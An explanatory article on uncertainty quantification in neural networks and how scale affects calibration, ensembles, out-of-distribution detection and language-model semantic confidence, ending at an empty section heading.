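# Does uncertainty quantification become harder as neural networks scale?

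## What uncertainty estimates measure and what scale changes

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that estimates how likely a model's prediction is to be wrong, and why. A doctor reading an automated diagnosis needs that estimate as well as the diagnosis, and so does any system that hands some cases to a person. Neural networks, the models behind modern image recognition and chatbots, have grown much larger, and researchers disagree about whether this makes their uncertainty easier or harder to estimate. They disagree partly about facts, but a fair amount of the disagreement arises because they measure different things under the same name.

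A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. A network that classifies photographs as cats or dogs returns a probability for each label, such as 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog. These probabilities are its predictive distribution, and the largest is its confidence.

Low confidence can have two different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to noise in the data, which more data of the same kind would not remove. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler, where the readings keep varying however many times one repeats the measurement. Epistemic uncertainty is due to limited knowledge. A classifier that has seen a hundred dogs and one cat will do badly on cats, and more cat photographs would fix this. A single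 predictive distribution does not distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty, so it is not enough to decide whether more data is worth paying for.

### Averaging over many networks

Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights. Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit the training data, so many settings usually fit about equally well but give different predictions on a new input. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that using only one of these settings is the fundamental reason networks tend to be overconfident.

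The Bayesian alternative keeps all the settings and weights them by plausibility. Write $w$ for the weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. Bayes' theorem gives

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}.$$

Here $p(w)$ is the prior, the plausibility of a setting before any data arrive, and $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$ is the likelihood, which measures how well that setting explains the data. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability distribution over the weights once the data are in. To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, one averages the predictions of every setting, each weighted by its posterior probability:

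$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\,dw.$$

This is the Bayesian model average. For a linear model with bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior is also Gaussian and the integral has an exact formula. A neural network's layers pass their outputs through non-linear functions, so the weights of an early layer sit inside the non-linearities of every later one, and the product of likelihood and prior no longer belongs to any family with a known integral. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) attributes the difficulty to this non-linear dependence. The denominator $p(\mathcal{D})$ cannot be computed exactly either, because it is also an integral over all the weights.

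Brute-force evaluation on a grid is also infeasible. With ten values per weight, a network of ten weights needs ten billion evaluations, and even small image classifiers have hundreds of thousands of weights. The remaining option is sampling, which means drawing $M$ settings of the weights from the posterior and averaging their predictions. But drawing from the posterior is also hard. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that simulates a particle moving over the posterior, and report that one sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

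Most practitioners use a deep ensemble instead. They train the same architecture several times from different random starts and average the results:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m).$$

$M$ is typically five to ten, because each member requires a full training run. Each member is the end point of an optimiser rather than a posterior sample, and all are weighted equally. Wilson and Izmailov still count the ensemble as an approximate Bayesian model average, because the goal is to approximate the integral, and faithful posterior samples are only one way to do that. Their argument depends on the difference between weight space, the set of possible parameter settings, and function space, the set of input-output functions that those settings compute. Two settings far apart in weight space can compute nearly the same function, in which case the second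 adds almost nothing to the average. Separate training runs tend to end in separate regions of good fit, where the functions differ. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that ensembles lose this advantage if the posterior has only one such region.

### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Once there are several predictions for one input, their disagreement becomes a measurement. The usual way to extract it relies on entropy, which for a distribution $p$ over labels is $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when the labels are equally likely. With the natural logarithm its unit is the nat. Writing $p_m$ for the prediction of member $m$ and $\bar p$ for the average prediction, the three quantities are

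$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The reasoning is that fixing one member removes all doubt about which network is right, so any entropy left in its prediction must be noise. Subtracting that remaining entropy from the total gives the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which equals the average divergence of the members from their mean prediction.

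Two-member ensembles on a two-label problem show how this works (values in nats):

| Member predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

All three ensembles have the same average prediction, an even split. In the top row, the members make fairly confident but conflicting predictions, so more data might resolve the disagreement. In the middle row, both members predict an even split. A user who saw only the average could not tell these cases apart.

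The decomposition is always correct as arithmetic, but its terms may not measure what their names suggest. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object that the aleatoric term is only the learner's current estimate of the noise, so it depends on how much the learner knows and cannot be cleanly separated from the epistemic term. They also argue that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. For example, a learner that considers every probability of "cat" from 0 to 1 equally plausible, the usual picture of knowing nothing, has about 0.19 nats of epistemic uncertainty and 0.50 of aleatoric under these formulas. The learner in the bottom row of the table, which has narrowed the probability to either 0 or 1, has 0.693 nats of epistemic uncertainty.

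Their experiments show the entanglement in practice. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the aleatoric estimate fell as the training set grew, although the new images were no less noisy than the old. It also fell considerably when the ensemble members had more capacity. The second result matters for any study of scale because the noise in a dataset cannot depend on the size of the network trained on it.

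Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, defends mutual information as the expected reduction in predictive uncertainty from learning the right parameters, which is the quantity needed for choosing what data to collect next. Both positions seem right, but for different uses. The safest reading of a falling epistemic term is only that the networks' predictions agree more, which may be because the networks have learned more or because they share the same mistake.

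### Judging whether an estimate is good

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and frequency of being right: of all the answers given 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_i$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each, and averages the gaps by bin size:

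$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_i \frac{|B_i|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_i) - \mathrm{conf}(B_i)\bigr|.$$

Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability a model gives the correct label, averaged over a test set, and higher is better. It is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. A confident error lowers the score greatly.

AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data, it measures how often they receive higher uncertainty than familiar inputs. It can also test whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

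These measures can give very different results for the same model. Suppose a two-label classifier answers ten questions, getting eight right with 99% confidence each and two wrong with 97% confidence each. Every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. The mean confidence is 98.6% but the accuracy is 80%, so the ECE computed with a single bin is 0.186. The mean log-likelihood is −0.709, slightly worse than the −0.693 of a model that always assigns 50% to each label. If the two labels are equally common, that model has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

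A model can therefore have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, or a high AUROC even if its percentages don't match its accuracy. Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by one constant, chosen on held-out data, before converting them to probabilities. This makes every prediction more or less confident without changing which label scores highest, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that it was surprisingly often the most effective remedy for miscalibration. In the ten-question example, it could lower the confidences towards 80% while keeping their order. When there are only two labels, it always keeps that order, so it can't correct a poor ranking.

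The same caution applies to epistemic uncertainty. If every score in a test shrinks a hundredfold, the AUROC stays the same. Larger networks may therefore produce lower estimates of epistemic uncertainty and still detect unfamiliar inputs as well as smaller ones do. The lower scores would still disrupt a system that raises an alarm at a fixed threshold.

### What grows, and what "harder" can mean

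In lecture notes, Valdenegro-Toro rates uncertainty estimation as relatively easy for linear models, difficult for image networks and very difficult for large language models, and attributes the difference to non-linearity and the number of parameters. This is a reasonable teaching summary, but the ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they combine several things that don't necessarily change together.

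"Scale" can refer to the number of training examples ($N$), the number of parameters ($P$) or the amount of computation ($C$), in the notation of *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2026). More data should reduce epistemic uncertainty. In classical models, where the data can determine every parameter, this uncertainty shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, and Rosso and colleagues find power laws of varying steepness in neural networks too. Adding parameters without adding data might be expected to increase it, because more parameter settings are left undetermined, but this matters only if those settings compute different functions. Extra computation can go into longer training, a bigger network or more ensemble members, and using more for one leaves less for the others. Developers usually raise all three quantities at once, so comparing last year's model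 with this year's cannot show which of them changed the uncertainty.

"Harder" can mean at least four things. The plainest meaning is that the estimates get worse, with a higher ECE, a lower log-likelihood or a lower AUROC on the same test. This meaning matters most to someone relying on the predictions.

The posterior may also become harder to approximate as networks grow, leaving practical methods further from the true Bayesian model average. Izmailov and colleagues warn that strong benchmark performance does not imply an accurate approximation. A method's predictions could therefore improve with scale even as its approximation of the posterior gets worse.

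A five-member ensemble takes five training runs and five evaluations per prediction, so it costs about five times as much as a single model at any size. The absolute cost still grows with the model, and a laboratory that can barely afford to train one very large model will not train five.

Finally, the estimates may become harder to check. A tester can compare confidence with outcomes, but Valdenegro-Toro notes that epistemic uncertainty has no ground-truth labels, because it is a property of the model, not of the data. Samplers are even harder to check. Papamarkou and colleagues observe that there is no straightforward way to verify that a sampler has converged on a posterior with many dimensions and many separate peaks, and that the field has not agreed on benchmarks.

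Wilson and Izmailov's case for optimism is that a large network is flexible enough to represent many different explanations that fit the data, and averaging over them should improve both accuracy and calibration. Others add that larger networks learn richer features, which make unfamiliar inputs easier to recognise.

By contrast, Kirsch hypothesises that a wide network may already average over many sub-networks. Separately trained copies would then converge on the same predictions, and the disagreement that should reveal their ignorance would fade. Papamarkou and colleagues, who support Bayesian methods, add that current samplers cannot accurately characterise the intricate posteriors of large networks, and that even a small ensemble of the largest models takes a lot of compute to train and run.

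## Whether richer features give image models better confidence

The argument that larger networks should give better uncertainty estimates starts from how an image classifier is built. Almost all of its layers turn a photograph $x$ into a list of numbers called features, $z = f(x)$. A final linear layer turns the features into a raw score, or logit, for each label, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The classifier's confidence therefore depends on the image only through $z$.

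A small network trained on a narrow dataset needs only the features that separate its training labels. A larger one that has first gone through pretraining, meaning training on millions of varied images, learns many more distinctions. The hope is that images of one class then form a tight cluster in feature space, that an ambiguous image lies between two clusters, and that an unfamiliar image lies away from all of them. If so, a simple score should be enough to find the doubtful cases. One such score is the confidence itself. Another is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class,

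$$d(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c),$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average feature list of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features within classes. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes a step count for more in directions where familiar images hardly vary.

A classifier can be very confident about an unfamiliar image that a distance score would flag. In a two-label classifier, a gap of 2 between the logits gives 88% confidence and a gap of 4 gives 98%. An image whose features lie far beyond the cats, on the side away from the dogs, will have a larger gap than a real cat and therefore get higher confidence.

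### Overconfidence and its one-number repair

Early evidence suggested that larger image models had less reliable confidence. In 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reported tests of ResNets, the leading convolutional image classifiers of the time, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Adding layers or widening them lowered the error rate but raised the ECE substantially. A 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 0.165, compared with 0.049 for LeNet-5, a five-layer design from the 1990s.

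The proposed explanation is that training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which a network can keep lowering by raising its confidence even after it classifies nearly every training image correctly. A larger network has more capacity to do this. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log-likelihood on test images got worse, so the network became more accurate but its probabilities got worse. Calibration was also worse with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and with batch normalisation (a rescaling step between layers), and the paper does not claim to have established causes.

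Temperature scaling repaired most of the damage. With logits $s_k$ for the labels $k$, it replaces the usual probabilities by

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}},$$

and chooses the temperature $T$ that gives the best log-likelihood on held-out images. A value above 1 softens the predictions. The ResNet's ECE fell from 0.165 to 0.013 and LeNet's from 0.049 to 0.020, so after the repair the larger network was the better calibrated of the two. More elaborate repairs did no better. When each label had its own multiplier, the fitted multipliers came out nearly equal, and a full matrix of multipliers overfitted so badly that the ResNet's ECE rose to 0.255.

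*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains that there is exactly one best temperature as long as the held-out set contains at least one mistake. At that temperature, the average loss on the held-out images equals the average loss that the scaled probabilities imply. The fit therefore makes the model as confident as it should be on average, which removes most of the miscalibration if most of it is general overconfidence.

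Temperature scaling does not identify which answers are wrong, so a better ranking of images by confidence has to come from the features. With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change which of two images gets the higher confidence, but only as a side effect. Suppose one image has probabilities (0.75, 0.125, 0.125) and another has (0.70, 0.30, 0), with the last value negligible. At $T = 2$ the top probabilities become 0.55 and 0.60, so the second image now has the higher confidence. The calculation uses no evidence about which answer is more likely to be right, so the swap is as likely to hurt the ranking as to help it.

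### Calibration in later generations

Four years later, the link between size and overconfidence looked much weaker. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured the calibration of 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, and on altered versions of it. The best-calibrated models included vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer, another design without convolutions. Both were also highly accurate.

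Within most model families, larger models had a slightly higher ECE on ordinary ImageNet images, even after temperature scaling. In BiT, a family of ResNets, R50x1 had an ECE of about 0.018, and the larger R101x3 had an ECE between 0.024 and 0.031, depending on the pretraining data. When pretraining grew from 1.3 million to 300 million images, R50x1's accuracy improved but its ECE was still 0.0185. This counts against the simplest version of the representation argument, in which richer features are enough to improve a model's confidence estimates.

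The trend reversed on corrupted images. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage at five severities. At the high severities, the larger models in most families had lower ECE. This is probably because their accuracy fell more slowly, so confidence levels suited to clean images stayed closer to their actual accuracy.

Differences in size and pretraining did not explain why some model families were better calibrated than others. At any given accuracy, ViTs were better calibrated than BiT models, and changing the size of a BiT model did not close the gap. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the architecture.

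The slight worsening with size deserves some scepticism, because ECE is a biased measurement. With many bins, each bin holds few images, so random error in its measured accuracy adds to the apparent gap between confidence and accuracy. This inflates ECE more for less accurate models. After temperature scaling, the BiT models' ECE changed almost linearly with their error rate, but whether it rose or fell depended on the number of bins.

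It also matters little for many decisions. Minderer and colleagues compared a large BiT model with a small one whose error rate was eight percentage points higher but whose ECE was 0.009 lower. They assumed a user could reject the least confident predictions for a fixed penalty. The large model had a lower overall penalty at every rejection rate up to 70%.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared six models of different generations and found that the newer ones were underconfident on ImageNet, a reversal of the earlier pattern of overconfidence. ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while an older ViT was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively. The study compares generations rather than sizes, and it cannot separate the effects of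 architecture, pretraining data and regularisation. But it rules out any general law that better classifiers are more overconfident.

Corrupting the images, a form of distribution shift, usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which worsens the calibration of an overconfident model and improves that of an underconfident one. The newer models were underconfident, so their ECE fell as the corruption became more severe. This improvement is partly due to two errors cancelling out, and recalibration can undo it. At the greatest severity, the ECE of EVA, one of the newer transformers, was 0.034 higher with a temperature chosen on clean images than with no correction.

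The advantage also did not carry over to medicine. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the architectures on ultrasound, X-ray, skin and retinal images. When they corrupted the skin images, ECE rose with the error rate, as in the older literature. They conclude that the robustness seen on ImageNet came from training, especially pretraining on large amounts of similar data, rather than from architecture. The convolutional networks were better calibrated on all four medical datasets, which also counts against the idea that transformers are better calibrated in general.

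### Ranking errors and spotting unfamiliar images

A single number can mostly correct a model's confidence percentages, so the representation argument matters more for ranking. *PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tests the argument most broadly, with ten types of task over 40 image and text datasets. Its image model, Plex, is a ViT with a modified last layer and a form of ensembling inside the network that takes little extra computation. The three versions have about 22, 87 and 325 million parameters. A combined score over 139 image measurements rose with model size, as did the uncertainty portion of that score.

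The individual measurements are less uniform. Average ECE fell with each step up in size, unlike in the study by Minderer and colleagues, although Plex's additions make the two hard to compare. Between the smallest and largest models, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose only from 0.867 to 0.877 on ImageNet and fell from 0.936 to 0.892 on CIFAR-10. One plausible explanation for the fall is that the large model makes so few mistakes on CIFAR-10 that the ones left are the hardest to recognise.

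Tran and colleagues also found that performance on the pretraining data predicts most of the abilities they tested. The correlation for detecting unseen classes was 0.99. The two clear exceptions were ECE and the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. So better pretraining reliably helps a model detect new kinds of object, but is much less reliable for helping it recognise its own mistakes.

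Architecture and training also affect how well a model recognises its mistakes. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) compares 523 ImageNet classifiers. One ViT was 99% accurate on the 47% of images where it was most confident. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a very large convolutional model, did not reach even 95% on any fraction of images selected this way.

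Pretraining greatly improves the detection of unfamiliar images. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 and tested whether they could tell its images from those of CIFAR-10, which has different but related classes. The best earlier AUROC was about 0.85. A ViT pretrained on the roughly 13 million images of ImageNet-21k reached 0.96 with the Mahalanobis distance. The researchers also took the test themselves and scored about 0.96.

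Their comparisons suggest that the features matter beyond their effect on accuracy. A BiT model with 91.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of 0.90, while a ViT with 91.0% accuracy had 0.96. They also stopped a label-trained ViT's training early so that its accuracy matched that of a ViT pretrained without labels. The label-trained ViT still had a higher AUROC, 0.93 compared with 0.89.

These images were probably not entirely unfamiliar to the model. ImageNet-21k covers thousands of everyday categories, very likely including cars, frogs and ships. The final classifier had no label for these objects, but the model had probably already learned features from images of them.

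Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) later measured the effect of size more directly in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They used DINOv3, a recent family of image models pretrained without labels, and left its weights unchanged. For each image, they computed a single Mahalanobis distance from the average of all familiar images, ignoring class labels. The table lists their AUROC figures beside those of Plex, which used plain confidence.

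| Model | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plex | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.864 | 0.906 | 0.954 |
| Plex | ImageNet | Places365 (scenes) | 0.773 | 0.801 | 0.831 |
| DINOv3 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| DINOv3 | 200 ImageNet classes | SSB-hard (other objects) | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| DINOv3 | 200 ImageNet classes | NINCO (other objects) | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |
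| DINOv3 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |

Results improve with model size on all the hard comparisons but get slightly worse on the easy one, between CIFAR-10 and house numbers, where they stay close to perfect. Barkley and colleagues also tried a much more complicated detector that models the features with a small diffusion network. On the ImageNet tests, the average gap between this detector and the simpler one shrank from 0.093 with the small model to 0.005 with the large one, as one would expect if the features, rather than the detector, limited performance. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) provides similar evidence from detecting defects in manufactured goods. The ImageNet accuracy achievable with a model's unchanged features explained 91% of the variation in how well a detector built on those features found defects.

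Models trained on both images and text can use class names to detect unfamiliar images. Fort and colleagues gave one such model, CLIP, only the names of the familiar and unfamiliar classes, and it separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.948. In practice, one rarely knows the unfamiliar classes in advance. Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy. Both results date from 2021, so they are weak evidence about current vision-language models.

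### Feature collapse

All these methods require an unfamiliar image to have different features from familiar ones. In feature collapse, the network maps different inputs to the same features. If $f(x) = f(x')$, every score computed from the features is the same for $x$ and $x'$, so changing the temperature, measuring distance or fitting a new last layer cannot separate them. Ordinary training allows feature collapse because the network can minimize the loss by learning only the distinctions that the labels require.

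In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small ResNet on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network could separate cats from vehicles without learning the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the dogs' features fell among those of the cats. Using Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

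To test how much scale helps with this, they trained a linear classifier on the features of familiar and unfamiliar images together, which no real detector could do. They treated its remaining error as error that no method can remove, though a non-linear classifier might remove a little more. The error shrank very slowly with larger models and more pretraining. With ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the largest model tested, it was still above 5% when telling ImageNet from a hard set of new classes.

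Existing detectors fell well short of even that limit. A distance score has to weight every feature direction before anyone knows which ones will matter. In four ImageNet classifiers, keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But Li and colleagues needed the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and a choice that helped with one set of images made detection worse on others.

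They also found a problem that better separation does not solve. Some ImageNet photographs show several labelled objects, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. Confidence scores distinguished these familiar but ambiguous images from new ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Because low confidence can mean either case, a user needs a second score to tell which it is.

Training on a narrow task can also spoil good features. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2 detected unfamiliar images well without further training, and that further training on ImageNet labels made it worse on three of four test sets. Fort and colleagues, however, got their good separation only after further training on CIFAR-100. The difference may lie in the quality of the starting features, because further training can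 do more damage to a model that already separates the images.

One remedy is to force the network to preserve distances, at least roughly:

$$a\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \;\le\; b\,\lVert x-x'\rVert, \qquad 0 < a \le b.$$

The left-hand inequality rules out collapse because it requires different inputs to have different features. In a residual network, each block computes $x + g(x)$. If training keeps $g$ from stretching any distance by more than a factor $\alpha < 1$, every distance after the block is at least $1-\alpha$ times what it was before. A designer can then add a last layer, such as a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features.

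The guarantee weakens with depth. With $\alpha = 0.5$, one block preserves at least half of any distance, but 24 blocks guarantee only $0.5^{24}$ of it, or about six parts in a hundred million. This is a worst case, and real networks may preserve far more. A good classifier also shouldn't preserve every distance. It should bring together two photographs of the same cat in different light, even though their pixel values are far apart.

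Changing only the last layer has done little to improve confidence estimates in image models. When Tran and colleagues added a Gaussian process layer to their large pretrained ViT, the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 fell from 0.929 to 0.927.

Insensitive features can make a network's confidence less reliable, as tests on satellite images show. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image networks, keeping their weights fixed and training only a linear layer on top of each. On clean images, networks pretrained on satellite or aerial data had an average ECE of 0.034, close to the 0.038 of those pretrained on ordinary photographs. The researchers then added synthetic clouds of medium severity. On the two datasets where every network received the same colour channels, this gave an ECE of 0.44 for the satellite-trained networks and 0.25 for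 the others.

The features of the satellite-trained networks changed less on cloudy images. On a similarity scale where 1 means an unchanged arrangement, they scored about 0.82, against 0.61 for the other networks. But they lost just as much of the information needed for the task, so accuracy collapsed while confidence hardly changed. Lehmann and colleagues present this as a correlation and a hypothesis, and their study does not isolate the effect of size. Still, it suggests that stable features are not necessarily good ones. Which network was best calibrated on clean images also barely predicted which would be best calibrated on cloudy ones.

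None of the three repairs tested solved the problem. Temperature scaling, with a constant fitted on clean images, did not help. Neither did an ensemble of five linear layers, which is unsurprising because all five received the same features. A Gaussian process layer roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

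## Whether larger language models know when they are likely to be wrong

A language model is also a classifier. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It writes by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. For a single step, calibration means the same as it does for an image classifier. But an answer can take hundreds of steps, and confidence in a whole answer can mean several things.

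Next-token calibration means that, of all the tokens a model gives a probability of 70%, 70% come next. This kind of calibration is enough for a multiple-choice question, where the answer is one letter. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 make an answer with a probability of 0.36. If asked for the capital of France, a model might divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Each wording then has a low probability, even if the model would never name another city.

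To measure a model's semantic confidence, researchers sample many answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and take the largest group's share of the samples. If the model is semantically calibrated, its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%.

One can also ask the model how sure it is. Users see only this stated confidence, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can be well calibrated in its token probabilities and badly calibrated in the confidence it states, or the reverse.

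*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) gave early reason for optimism by showing that calibration improved as models grew. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) points out that this was next-token calibration on multiple-choice questions, and reports no such improvement in semantic calibration, where even small models already did well.

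### Why pretraining tends to calibrate answers

Pretraining adjusts a language model to predict a huge collection of text, one token at a time, with as low a log loss (negative log-likelihood) as possible. This procedure does not explicitly train the model's confidence in an answer's meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues explain semantic calibration by arguing that a model without it would have a higher log loss.

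Suppose that on some set of questions a model puts 70% of its probability on its favoured answer, which is right only 60% of the time. Now scale down every wording of the favoured answer by the same factor, so that together they have 60%, and scale up everything else to 40%. The average loss per question changes by

$$-0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}\;-\;0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\;\approx\;0.092-0.115\;=\;-0.023\ \text{nats}.$$

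The adjustment raises the loss slightly when the favoured answer is right and lowers it by more when that answer is wrong. If the favoured answer had been right 70% of the time, the same adjustment would have raised the loss by 0.022 nats. A model with this kind of miscalibration could therefore easily have had a lower loss.

The general adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording $z$ of the favoured answer by $e^{\tau(c)}$, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Here $c$ is the semantic confidence and $\tau$ is any function with values between −1 and 1. In the example, $\tau(0.7)\approx-0.44$. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no choice of $\tau$ lowers its loss.

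The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. It assumes that pretraining finds any improvement the network can easily learn, and that this particular adjustment is easy to learn. The second assumption is less obvious because the model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as a final answer, it has to start shifting probability at the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues show that a small added circuit can do this if it has access to the model's confidence in its favoured answer at each point in the text. The model therefore needs an estimate of how its answers would be distributed before it writes any of them, but it doesn't need to identify the right one.

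Researchers tested calibration in over 650 experiments on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from two trivia sets and two mathematics sets, with 50 answers sampled per question. Nearly all the base models, which had only been pretrained, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

Size made little difference to the calibration of these base models. Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, because developers rarely publish full training details, and found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters was an exception that fits the theory well. It was poorly calibrated when it answered grade-school mathematics problems in full sentences, and it was also unusually hard to train to predict its own answers. There may be a minimum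 size below which the mechanism fails.

A small model can be calibrated and still be less useful than a large one. If it gets 20% of questions right, it will have low confidence in most of its answers, while a larger model can be confident and correct much more often.

The result also helps explain the overconfident image classifiers of 2017. Developers of image classifiers watch the error rate and often keep training after the loss on test images has started to rise, whereas developers of language models watch the loss and stop before it rises. If this explanation is right, training habits caused much of the overconfidence that seemed to come from model size.

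The mechanism applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect a model to be miscalibrated on questions about popular misconceptions, because it can predict human text well by repeating the misconceptions.

Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, also breaks the mechanism, because the model usually can't predict its final answer to a hard mathematics problem before doing the steps. Base models that reasoned this way were underconfident on grade-school problems. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong answers, semantic confidence is 60%, even though the most common answer to such problems is almost always right. The same models were calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer immediately.

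To check the explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict the final answers of five Qwen2.5 models without the reasoning. Calibration was worst where this prediction was worst, mostly in the chain-of-thought tests. This matters for scale because developers use reasoning to get better answers from a model of a given size. The model could not have produced those answers immediately, so we cannot expect it to know their distribution in advance.

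### Semantic entropy and the price of repeated answers

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues popularised in 2024, is the ordinary entropy computed from each group's share of the sampled answers. It uses every group, whereas semantic confidence uses only the largest.

If a model gives 50 differently worded answers that all name Paris, their semantic entropy is zero, while the entropy over the wordings is $\ln 50\approx3.9$ nats. If 35 of the 50 answers name one city, 10 a second and 5 a third, the semantic entropy is 0.80 nats. High semantic entropy is a sign that the model may be making something up.

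Estimating semantic confidence by sampling requires only one trained model, unlike a deep ensemble, but the model has to answer every question many times. Nakkiran and colleagues generated 50 answers to each question and, outside mathematics, used another language model to decide which ones meant the same. Using fewer samples reduces computation but makes the estimate noisier. If the true semantic confidence is 70%, an estimate from 50 samples has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and an estimate from 5 samples has one of about 20. The number of samples needed for a given precision doesn't depend on the size of the model, but each sample takes more computation when the model is larger.

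Semantic entropy also can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A request to name any French city has many correct answers, so the entropy may be high even when the model knows them all. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has zero entropy. Comparing several models, or several versions produced by Bayesian fine-tuning, can reveal such a mistake only if they don't all make it.

### Drift in long texts

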